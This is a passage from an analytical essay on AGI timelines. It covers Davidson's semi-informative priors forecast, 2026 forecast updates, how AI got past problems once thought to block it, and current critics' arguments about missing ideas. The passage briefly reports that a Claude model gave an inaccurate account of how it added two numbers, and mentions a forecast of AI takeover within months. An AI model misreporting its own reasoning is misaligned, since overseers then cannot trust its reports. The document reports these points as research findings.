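Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one success:

P(success in the next m years) = m/(N − 1 + n + m)

Davidson preferred a first-trial probability of 1/300. With N = 300, n = 64 and m = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2 per cent. Laplace's rule is the case N = 2, which gives 16/81, or about 20 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between these forecasts comes from a judgement about how hard AGI looked in 1956.

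Under the formula, if the first-trial probability is 1/N and no attempts have failed yet, the chance of success within N − 1 years is exactly one half. Choosing 1/300 therefore means expecting an even chance of AGI within 299 years of 1956.

### Where the first-trial probability comes from

Nobody can measure the first-trial probability, so Davidson estimated it from four reference classes. The table gives his estimates and the forecast that the formula above produces from each.

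| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI, 2021 to 2036 | How informative he found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | At least 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | Most |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | At most 1/100, or 1/300 on stricter assumptions | 8.9%; 4.2% | Weakly |
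| Developments that transformed work and society | At most 1/130 | 7.7% | Somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6.4% | Least |

He listed 11 ambitious technologies that took a median of 75 years to complete. Taken at face value, that median gives N = 76 and a forecast of about 10 per cent. But all 11 were successes, so he allowed for selection bias, and his cautious estimate makes the median wait about four times as long.

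Davidson set an upper limit on the chance by considering the technologies that people were trying to build in 2020. If ten such projects each had a high chance of success every year, we would expect many transformative inventions every decade, and we don't see that many. He put little trust in the exact figure for the limit.

AGI must be less likely in any given year than a transformative development of any kind, so he uses the frequency of such developments to set an upper limit on its chance. He assumes that there have been only two in history, and counting one more or one fewer would change the limit a good deal.

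The figure for conjectures comes from AI Impacts' half-life of 117 years. It is based on the best data of the four, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100 and described all the arguments for it as fairly weak. Anyone choosing a value in 2021 already knew that AGI had not arrived. If that knowledge made a low value seem reasonable, the formula counted the same failures twice.

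### The other choices

The number of virtual successes measures how sure we were about the difficulty at the start. If the initial chance is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the chance after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). For example, if we start at 1/100 and then see 50 failures, the estimate falls to 1/105 with ten virtual successes, 1/150 with one, and 1/600 with a tenth of one. Davidson thought that values between 0.5 and 1 gave the most sensible updates.

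Whatever value one picks, the yearly chance eventually falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, so the yearly chances add up to infinity and eventual success remains certain, though the wait may be very long. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of failing for 10,000 years is 3 per cent with one virtual success and 12 per cent with half a virtual success.

The start date matters less than one might expect. One could argue for starting in 5000 BC, since people have arguably wanted to automate their work since then. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, counting the almost 7,000 added years of failure equally would cut the forecast from 8.9 per cent to 0.2 per cent. But a year in the Bronze Age was hardly as good an attempt at AGI as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weighted the years by technological progress, the added years counted as only 139 modern ones, and the forecast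 fell only to 5 per cent. Starting in 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a brain might use, raises it to 12 per cent.

The definition of a trial matters more. If each calendar year is a trial, a year counts the same whether ten people are working on the problem or a hundred thousand. As an alternative, Davidson treated each 1 per cent increase in the total research ever done on AI as a trial. He assumed that this total grows by 11 per cent a year for AI and 4.3 per cent for a typical research field, so each year of AI research counts as about two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 past years become about 159 and the 16 future years about 40. With N = 300, the forecast is then 40/(299 + 159 + 40), or 8 per cent, nearly double the original.

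He also counted every 1 per cent increase in the computation used to train the largest AI system. This gave about 15 per cent, because computing was getting cheaper and developers were spending more on it.

In 2021, Davidson combined all three ways of counting and gave a 10 per cent initial weight to AGI being impossible. His central estimate was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, with low and high estimates of 1 and 18 per cent. His central estimate for 2100 was only 20 per cent.

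### Allowing for impossibility

If we give some weight to the chance that general AI is impossible, eventual success is no longer guaranteed. Long failure then counts as some evidence of impossibility, because it is what we should expect if the task cannot be done.

Suppose that we start with a weight of 20 per cent on AGI being impossible and, if it is possible, a first-trial probability of 1/100. In a world where AGI is possible, the chance of 64 straight failures is 99/163, or about 61 per cent. In a world where it is impossible, the chance is 100 per cent. Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards whichever hypothesis made the observations more likely, gives:

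P(impossible | 64 failures) = 0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.607) = 29%

The remaining 71 per cent is the probability that AGI is possible. Multiplying it by the earlier forecast of 8.9 per cent gives a 6.3 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. After a thousand years of failure, the probability that AGI is impossible would be almost three-quarters.

Davidson points out that, oddly, a more optimistic starting assumption would have led this calculation to a lower forecast. With a first-trial probability of 1/10, 64 failures would have surprised us much more, so the weight on impossibility would have jumped to 67 per cent and the forecast would have been 5.9 per cent.

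We therefore cannot use the model to work out whether AGI will arrive eventually, because the result depends on the probability we assign at the start to AGI being impossible. If we assign zero, eventual success is certain, and if we assign 20 per cent, the chance of success starts at 80 per cent. We have to base that probability on other evidence, namely the working example of the human brain and the arguments about what machines can do.

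### What the method leaves out

Davidson's forecaster went into isolation in 1956. Each year she learns how many people are working on AI, how much computation they use and whether AGI has arrived. She hears nothing about what AI systems can do, how they work or what AI researchers expect. If she applies the simplest version of the formula, with N = 300, and AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, she puts the chance that it arrives in the next ten years at 10/(299 + 70 + 10), or 2.6 per cent. Progress short of AGI, such as programs learning to play chess, does not change this figure.

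Davidson deliberately left this evidence out to give people a starting point they could adjust. He said such a method is of little use when we can measure how far a project has come and how fast it is moving. In 2021, he noted that anyone who could rule out AGI before the end of 2025 should lower the central estimate from 8 per cent to 4.6 per cent.

Critics objected most strongly to the assumption that the chance of success stays constant. Inventors in ancient Greece had no chance of making an electric light bulb, however many of them tried. By the late 1870s, inventors had electricity and much better vacuum pumps, and one of them was almost bound to succeed. On this view, the chance stays close to zero for most of a project's life and then climbs steeply, so early failures are very weak evidence about whether the project will eventually succeed.

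Defenders of the model answer that much invention resembles buying lottery tickets. Thomas Edison's team tested thousands of plant materials for a filament, and a different order of testing could have brought success much sooner. But this testing was the last stage of the work, when inventors already had electricity, glass bulbs and a good idea of what they were looking for.

Davidson himself answered by modeling AGI as a series of steps that researchers must complete in order. The yearly chance of AGI then starts very low, rises for some decades and slowly declines. If this model and the simple one gave the same chance of AGI in the first hundred years, their yearly chances after about fifty years were within a factor of two of each other. They were this close because the isolated forecaster does not know how many steps remain, and for all she knows there is only one.

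The answer depends heavily on how many breakthroughs remain. Suppose AGI still needs three, that each has resisted 64 years of effort, and that progress on one tells us nothing about the others. Even under Laplace's generous rule, the chance of getting all three was 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, by 2036 and 22 per cent by 2120. If important conceptual gaps do remain, and are as independent as this calculation assumes, they are a much stronger reason to expect a long wait than the number of years that have passed.

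### Forecasts in 2026

Forecasters who look at evidence about AI now expect AGI much sooner than the isolated forecaster would. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that most of its expert panel expected AGI before 2100, with a median date of 2050. AGI would count as having arrived once more than half the panel agreed that it existed. According to Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person. This definition requires more skill than the one used here, and it adds a cost limit, though a looser one than Davidson's.

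Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich. Its list of predictions for the next twelve months ends with "AGI 2027", with no definition of AGI. Benaich grades his predictions every year, and of the previous ten, two came true, five partly did and three failed. But nobody can grade the AGI prediction without a definition.

The shortest detailed forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so capable that a company with it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates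 had barely changed, and admitted that their original method had huge weaknesses. It extrapolated the length of coding task that AI could complete, but nobody knew what length would amount to an automated coder.

Three months later the group sharply revised its forecasts. METR had estimated that Anthropic was progressing in AI about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was multiplying the pace by about 1.7. Even in their most aggressive August forecast, this had less than a 4 per cent chance of happening by November. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that before 2028 AI will be better than top experts at virtually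 all tasks, a higher bar than AGI.

Tom Davidson's thinking has also changed since 2021. Lifland and colleagues cite a newer toy model of his that predicts superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in around a year, but only if AI can keep speeding up its own development through better software, without waiting for more hardware.

Others have shortened their forecasts. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. He also lists many sceptics.

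### How much evidence would justify a short forecast?

With N = 300, the isolated forecaster's formula gives a 1/370 chance of AGI arriving in 2027 alone, or odds of 1 to 369. To raise this to an even chance, someone would need evidence that is 369 times as likely to appear if AGI arrives in 2027 as if it doesn't.

We often have evidence this strong. For example, the chance that a particular house will be finished in a particular week is small until we see the decorators packing up. AI systems already produce new mathematics and do much of the work of AI research, and someone isolated since 1956 would surely revise her forecast if she learned this. A low starting figure is therefore a poor reason to dismiss a short forecast today. It matters more whether the evidence concerns all of AGI or only part of it.

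In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thinks that METR's findings on how fast AI is speeding up AI research cover only part of AI progress. They do not show that AI with superhuman skill in that field would soon surpass people at everything else, since progress elsewhere might have to wait for data that developers can gather only slowly. Tadepalli also suspects that some of Anthropic's acceleration came from having more computing power for experiments. I find the first point persuasive as a reason to doubt a date as early as 2027, but it is a much weaker reason to expect AGI to take many decades, because collecting data is slow but not impossible.

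Recent forecasts have also mostly been too cautious. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with actual progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Someone who expected the leaders' six-month promises to take 6 to 18 months would have predicted progress well.

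Eighteen months is a short test, and it covers a period when progress was speeding up. In 1967, Kahn and Wiener also did well on computing, where they could follow a trend, but badly on inventions that needed a discovery nobody had made. The forecasts for 2027 similarly rely on trends, so they are most likely to fail if AGI needs something the trends do not measure.

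## How did AI get past problems once thought to block it?

From the 1950s to the 1990s, critics of AI argued that machines would need common sense, a way of working out what an action leaves unchanged, a way of handling ambiguous language, and symbols connected to things in the world. Many expected that someone would have to solve these problems before a machine could translate a novel or hold a conversation. Machines now do both, although specialists still don't agree on solutions to most of these problems.

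The best-known critic was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who set out his case in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965), written for RAND, an American research institute. He could point to many failures. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but in October 1960 the chess program he had written with two colleagues lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus found that translation and problem solving had also stagnated after early success, while pattern recognition had started late and soon stalled. He compared the researchers' claims of progress to those of a man who climbs a tree and claims progress towards the Moon.

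The programs of the time applied explicit rules to separate pieces of information. Dreyfus argued that people also take account of background cues without examining each one, distinguish what is essential from what is not, and act on ambiguous information without first making it exact. He thought everyday intelligence depended on these abilities, and that machines would acquire them only if someone invented an entirely different kind of computer.

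In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies*, Papert (1968) mocked Dreyfus's later suggestion that a computer could not be expected to move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. Dreyfus also lost a chess game to a program from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1967, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon and his colleagues had estimated that a person considers fewer than 100 positions before a move. Deep Blue examined about 200 million a second, so it did not need the human ability to notice where to look.

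### Common sense

John McCarthy, an organiser of the Dartmouth workshop, proposed in 1959 to write everyday knowledge in logic so that a program could draw conclusions from it. Dreyfus objected that the list of facts would never end. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, its jockey and its past results. But the horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey might have just had a fight with the owner. A program could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes miss the fact that decided the race.

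The most determined attempt to write down common-sense knowledge was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984. Over more than three decades, his staff entered millions of facts and rules by hand. Lenat hoped Cyc would eventually learn most of the rest by reading, but it never reached that point, though it did have some commercial uses.

In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test in which a program must work out what a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" is the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase, and grammar doesn't help to tell which. In a 2016 contest the best program got 58 per cent of these questions right. By 2019 programs built on pretrained language models scored about 90 per cent.

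Developers had trained those programs on thousands of similar puzzles, so their scores were weaker evidence of common sense than Levesque had hoped for. Later models answer such questions without special training. They learned facts about suitcases from text, so developers bypassed the problem without having to list those facts or define common sense. The models still make occasional mistakes that a child would not.

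### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a difficulty in using logic to plan and called it the frame problem. Suppose a chair is in the kitchen and a robot paints it blue. A program can deduce from a rule about painting that the chair is now blue. It can't deduce that the chair is still in the kitchen, because the rule does not mention location. A programmer could add a rule for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 1,000 facts would require almost 100,000 rules.

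Raymond Reiter published a solution in 1991 that needs roughly one rule for each fact F:

F is true after action A if and only if A makes F true, or F was true before and A does not make F false.

The programmer lists the few actions that affect each fact, and the rule covers all the others. This works well when somebody knows which actions affect which facts.

Philosophers had meanwhile taken up a broader version of the problem. Daniel Dennett imagined a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room containing a time bomb. The battery and the bomb are on the same wagon, and the robot pulls the wagon out without deducing that the bomb will come too. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions, but the bomb explodes just after the robot proves that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A robot has to ignore most facts without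 first examining them, which was also Dreyfus's point about the horses.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks tried to avoid the problem by giving his robots no detailed internal description of the world that would need updating. Instead, they repeatedly sensed their surroundings and responded through layers of simple behaviours. Brooks recalls in *Peer Review* that a reviewer called an early paper on the philosophy behind this "an extended, wandering complaint". The design led directly to the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that had sold more than 30 million units by 2020.

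AI agents that write software use a similar remedy, though their work takes more planning than cleaning a floor. They search for code that depends on the part they changed, run the tests and repair what they broke, all without a list of what each edit leaves unchanged. Training has made them fairly good at guessing what is relevant, and checking catches many of their mistakes. Reiter solved the narrow problem of stating in logic what an action leaves unchanged, but nobody has found a general rule for deciding what is relevant.

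### Ambiguous language

By the mid-1960s five American government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked in the field, had come to believe that fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable. In his example, which Dreyfus quotes, a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it: "The box was in the pen." Readers know that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box wouldn't fit in a writing pen. Bar-Hillel claimed that no imaginable program could work this out, and called the idea of supplying a computer with a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical".

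Dreyfus added that the meaning of each word depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are also uncertain. A program that had to settle every meaning exactly could therefore never settle the first one.

Researchers first tried dictionaries and rules of grammar. In the late 1980s a group at IBM turned to statistics, using records of the Canadian parliament in English and French. To translate a French sentence f, their program looked for the English sentence e with the highest value of:

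P(e) × P(f | e)

The first factor measures how plausible e is as English, and the second measures how likely f is as a translation of e. The program compared probabilities without having to determine what a word meant.

Neural networks, which became the dominant approach to AI in the 2010s, avoid Dreyfus's circle by leaving meanings vague at first. A language model starts with a list of numbers for each word that blends the word's possible senses. Each layer of the network then adjusts these lists using those of other words in the context. By the later layers, "toy box" has shifted the list for "pen" towards the sense of "playpen", though no step required an exact definition of either term.

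Current models translate Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly. The sentence is famous, so their training data probably includes discussions of it, but they also handle new sentences of the same kind. So for most practical purposes, developers have solved the problem of ambiguity.

Dreyfus was partly right about how AI would get past these problems. He wrote that a computer could understand language only if someone programmed it to learn about the world, but he thought learning required the human abilities that machines lacked. He also quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who wondered whether anyone could design a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A neural network fits that description quite well, and it runs on an ordinary digital computer.

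### Connecting symbols to the world

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every symbol leads only to more symbols. He called the question of how symbols get their meaning the symbol grounding problem, and argued that some must get it from the senses. The philosopher John Searle had argued in 1980 that a program could manipulate Chinese symbols perfectly and still understand nothing.

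Pointing at something does not by itself show what a word means. In an example Dreyfus borrowed from Ludwig Wittgenstein, a teacher points at a table and says "brown", and a child can't tell whether the word refers to the colour, the shape or the table. Developers have made progress on this problem by training networks on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures. "Brown" appears with brown tables, dogs and shoes, which have the colour in common.

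Even text contains more information about the world than Harnad's comparison suggests. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, at MIT, examined language models trained only on text. They could read the approximate latitude and longitude of cities from the models' internal activity. A model can use such information to answer questions about distance without any direct experience of the places.

Philosophers still disagree about whether an AI system means anything by its words, but this did not stop developers from building systems that describe photographs and follow spoken instructions.

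### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation end up far ahead of methods that depend on researchers' knowledge of a subject. In chess, researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game were dismayed when Deep Blue won by massive search. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, methods that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did much more computation.

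Sutton credits the falling price of computation. Suppose a researcher's insight into chess improves a program as much as ten times more computation would. If the price of computation halves every two years, a rival can buy the same advantage after 2 × log₂ 10 years, or a little under seven. The researcher could use the cheaper computation too, but Sutton finds that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a program and make the extra computation harder to use. The knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and a breakthrough comes from search or learning on a larger scale.

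Brooks replied within about a week, in *A Better Lesson*, that Sutton had overlooked the human ingenuity that went into designing and training the networks. The networks that had transformed image recognition were convolutional, meaning engineers had designed them to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. People also chose the architecture, the training method and the labelled examples. Brooks thought that some of the knowledge the networks lacked still mattered, such as the fact that stop signs are red. One network mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He also objected to how much power the computing took, since a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a brain uses 20.

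Part of this objection has weakened. In 2020, researchers at Google showed that networks without convolution could match or beat convolutional ones if trained on hundreds of millions of images instead of about a million. Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for universities, but large companies have kept paying for it.

Sutton also chose his examples from methods that succeeded. Japan's Fifth Generation project combined a general method, logical deduction, with a great deal of parallel computing, and it failed. So generality and computation are not enough, and researchers have to find a method that keeps improving as computation grows. Deep Blue relied partly on human chess knowledge, since its designers had built thousands of chess features into the part that evaluated positions. Go is a better example. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero learned entirely by playing itself, and won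 100 games to 0 against a version of AlphaGo that had studied human games.

The economist Brad DeLong thinks the lesson has proved truer than Sutton would have dared imagine for problems of search and learning. But DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, also asks whether it has limits and where they are. (Sutton himself is now a critic of language models.)

Even if Sutton is right, understanding may still be useful. He advises researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other minds, and instead build in methods that can discover such things. Finding those methods may require understanding how learning works.

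### The argument over alchemy

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google, accepting a prize at the field's leading conference, said that "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that the field relied more and more on tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly. Dreyfus had made the same comparison in 1965, but he meant that AI researchers, like alchemists trying to make gold, were using methods that could never reach their goal.

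In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, and gave the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer as examples. He wrote that criticising the field for its lack of theory was like criticising James Watt for not being Carnot.

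"Almost always" is too strong, since theory came before both the laser and the atomic bomb. LeCun's own list is mixed too. Radio came before information theory, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations predicted radio waves more than twenty years before anyone produced them on purpose. Alan Turing described a universal computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

The two sides disagreed less than it seemed. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi had not meant "alchemy" as an insult and did not want the field to slow down. They mainly wanted better experiments, like those physicists use to explain complicated systems, rather than more mathematics. They thought "because it worked" should be a justification of last resort.

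A network failed to train after a change in how a computer rounded numbers, and Rahimi presented this as a sign of how fragile the methods were. A colleague then traced the failure to an ordinary software bug, in which the rounding turned a setting of 0.999 into 1 and caused divisions by zero. But Recht stood by two other cases, in which just adding numbers in a different order led gradient descent to drastically different results. Without a theory, it is hard to tell whether a failure comes from a bug or from the method itself.

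### Can people build what they don't understand?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares address this question in *What makes you think people can build superhuman AI*, on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that natural selection produced human intelligence without understanding anything, and that gradient descent has likewise produced capable AI without requiring its users to understand intelligence. They write that understanding may help but can't be a requirement.

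Gradient descent is better evidence than evolution about what people can do, since it has worked within a few decades. But it has not yet produced AGI, so it can't show that people will reach AGI without more understanding.

Yudkowsky used to stress the opposite point, that AI researchers needed to understand intelligence. In *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he recalls meeting a man who thought neural networks were wonderful because they solved problems and nobody knew how. Yudkowsky replied that ignorance is a fact about a person's state of mind, so it could not be what made the networks work. He accused several generations of AI researchers of looking for ways to avoid the mystery of intelligence. He wrote that alchemists had memorised libraries of things to do with acid, and that everything became much easier once chemists understood what they were doing.

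Yudkowsky conceded that some methods would eventually work without understanding, although one of them might need a computer the size of the Moon. He misjudged how soon such a method would succeed, as did the economist Robin Hanson. On the blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of creating human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's essay, a reader objected that machine learning already produced algorithms that outperformed other methods even though people did not understand them.

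Yudkowsky's two positions are compatible. Chemistry did make it easier to transform substances, and a theory of intelligence might make AI easier to build and control. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, another page on the book's website, still says that people could in principle understand intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares now think developers may build superhuman AI before anyone does, which is one reason they want developers to stop.

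### How narrow is AI's epistemic base?

Mokyr argued that improvement stalls when people know little beyond the fact that a technique works. Whether AI developers are in that position depends on which knowledge we count. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, also from Yudkowsky and Soares, distinguishes the process of growing an AI from the resulting AI. Engineers know a great deal about the process but very little about how the AI works inside.

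Scaling laws belong to the first kind of knowledge. They let developers test an idea on small models before paying for a large one, but a measured law can mislead when nobody can explain it. The 2020 law led developers to spend most of their extra computation on larger models and relatively little on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind repeated the measurements more carefully and found that size and text should grow at about the same rate. The computation for training is roughly:

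C = 6 × N × D

DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10²³ operations. Its successor, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about 6 × 10²³. Chinchilla did better on most tests with a quarter of the parameters, which meant that for about two years developers had been training models that were too big for the amount of computation they used.

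Learning theory offers explanations, but the classical ones are too weak for neural networks. Suppose a program chooses one function from a list of M, using n examples. A standard theorem holds that, with probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples is no more than:

error on the training examples + √((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

A network with a million weights of 32 bits each can compute up to 2^(32,000,000) functions, so ln M is about 22 million. With 50,000 training pictures, the square root is about 15. The theorem therefore guarantees only an error rate below 1,500 per cent, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100 per cent.

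In 2016 Recht and four colleagues, led by Chiyuan Zhang, ran the kind of simple experiment he would later call for. They gave 50,000 pictures random labels, so that a cat might be labelled "truck", and trained ordinary networks on them. The networks learned every label but did no better than chance on new pictures. So an inability to memorise can't explain why the same networks generalise from correct labels. Something about real data and the training method must lead them to better solutions, and theorists are still working out what.

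Newer theory has had some practical success. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the settings for training should change as a network gets wider. They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results for the GPT-3 model of that size. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as training the large model once.

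Interpretability research, which studies the inside of trained models, has begun to explain how they produce their answers. In March 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how a version of Claude completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found internal activity representing Texas, which led to "Austin". When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found that the model added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate of the total with an exact calculation of the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

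Those researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In the same month, a Google DeepMind team reported that one of the field's favourite tools detected harmful requests less well than a much simpler method, and the team gave the tool lower priority. OpenAI researchers had a more useful result in June 2025, when they found a pattern of internal activity behind a model's broadly bad behaviour after faulty training and corrected the behaviour with a few hundred good examples.

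AI's epistemic base is therefore fairly wide for training but narrow for trained models. It is much wider than Jenner's was for vaccination, and closer to that of engineers who had good tables of material strengths but no theory of atoms. Cheap computation also postpones the stall Mokyr described, because developers can try thousands of training recipes on small models, though this helps less with faults that appear only in the largest models.

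### What the missing knowledge cost

Some of the ideas that made deep networks trainable look trivial now. *“Obvious” Insights Take Time*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes two of them. One is to scale down the random starting weights. A network passes numbers through many layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. With 1,000 inputs per layer and random weights of typical size 1, the sums are about √1,000, or 32, times larger than the inputs. After five layers, the numbers are about 30 million times larger. Dividing the starting weights by √1,000 prevents this.

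The other idea was to change the function that each unit applies to its sum. Researchers long used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), whose slope is never more than 1/4. Gradient descent multiplies these slopes together as it works back through the network, so after ten layers they shrink the signal to a millionth or less. The replacement leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 for positive numbers, so multiplying by it there doesn't shrink the signal.

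Yudkowsky and Soares date the first trick to six decades after 1943, when the earliest neural networks appeared. That is slightly too late, since LeCun and colleagues recommended a similar rule in 1998. Kunihiko Fukushima had used the second function as early as 1969, but it became standard only around 2011. With a theory of how signals travel through deep networks, people would have known why these ideas mattered.

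Theory also slowed the field when people concluded more from a result than it proved. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable weights cannot do certain simple tasks, such as outputting 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. Suppose such a network outputs 1 only when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than t, where each input x is 1 if on and 0 if off. It must output 0 when both inputs are off, so t is at least 0. It must output 1 when either input is on alone, so w₁ and w₂ are both greater than t. Because t is not negative, their sum is also greater than t, and the network wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on.

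The proof is correct, but it doesn't apply to networks with more layers. Many researchers nevertheless took it as a reason to give up on neural networks. Someone had applied gradient descent to networks with several layers by 1967, but the method became popular only in 1986. LeCun says a second period of neglect, lasting more than ten years, came about because gradient descent might settle on an answer that wasn't the best. Researchers preferred methods that provably reached the best answer, even where neural networks worked better. LeCun was one of the researchers they neglected, so he isn't neutral, but the later success of neural networks supports his account.

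Governments and companies withdrew money for more practical reasons. In 1966 an American committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most of the funding soon ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British government that AI methods failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities multiplied at every step. Britain then ended most of its university research in the field. In the late 1980s companies lost interest in expert systems, which applied hand-written rules, because they were expensive to update and failed on cases the rules did not cover. In each case the programs lacked something researchers did not know how to supply, such as knowledge of the world or a good way to learn it.

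Part of the delay came from slow computers, so better ideas alone would not have removed it. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning famous in 2012, needed about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. A good workstation in 1990 could do roughly ten million operations a second, so training AlexNet on one would have taken about 1,600 years.

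## Which missing ideas are said to hold AI back now?

Developers bypassed most of the problems that early critics expected to stop AI. Today's critics, several of whom helped invent the methods they now criticise, point to different problems. They think present methods will fall short of AGI without at least one idea that nobody has found yet.

A missing idea could halt AI progress permanently, however much developers spend. It could also slow progress by making each gain require more computation. If each tenfold increase in computation cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, for example, halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation. Or it could make developers change their methods, in which case AI might keep improving without a visible pause but work quite differently. Only a permanent halt would contradict the posed-task argument, because people who keep working on a task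 can try another method.

### Inventing explanations

In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, David Deutsch argues that people create knowledge by guessing at explanations and then criticising their guesses, an idea he takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. Bayesian updating can't replace the guessing, in his view, because it only adjusts or chooses among hypotheses that somebody already has. Nobody knows how to program the guessing itself. Deutsch believes that every interesting problem is soluble, but he does not expect present methods to solve this one.

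Deutsch gives the example of chess programs, which programmers have improved since 1948 by restricting the search more and more to moves likely to lead to checkmate. A person can also play for the most interesting position, refuse to play or invent a different game. Deutsch concludes that anyone who wants AGI will have to stop training programs towards a testable objective.

If Deutsch is right, trial and error will not get developers far. He agrees with Alan Turing that people will know an AGI when they see one, but he sees no reason to think that a program which fools a judge for longer is closer to being a person. Developers would have no way to measure their progress. AGI would be more like the atomic bomb, which needed a theory first, than the steam engine, which was built before its theory was worked out.

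Deutsch's view predicts trained systems will not find problems worth solving and explain them. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports that he accepted a test proposed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Deutsch would be convinced if a future GPT-8 solved quantum gravity (the problem of reconciling gravity with quantum mechanics) and explained why it picked that problem and how it reached the answer. No system has done this. AI has produced new mathematics, but mostly on problems people gave it. Deutsch thinks choosing what to pursue is the main part of human thought.

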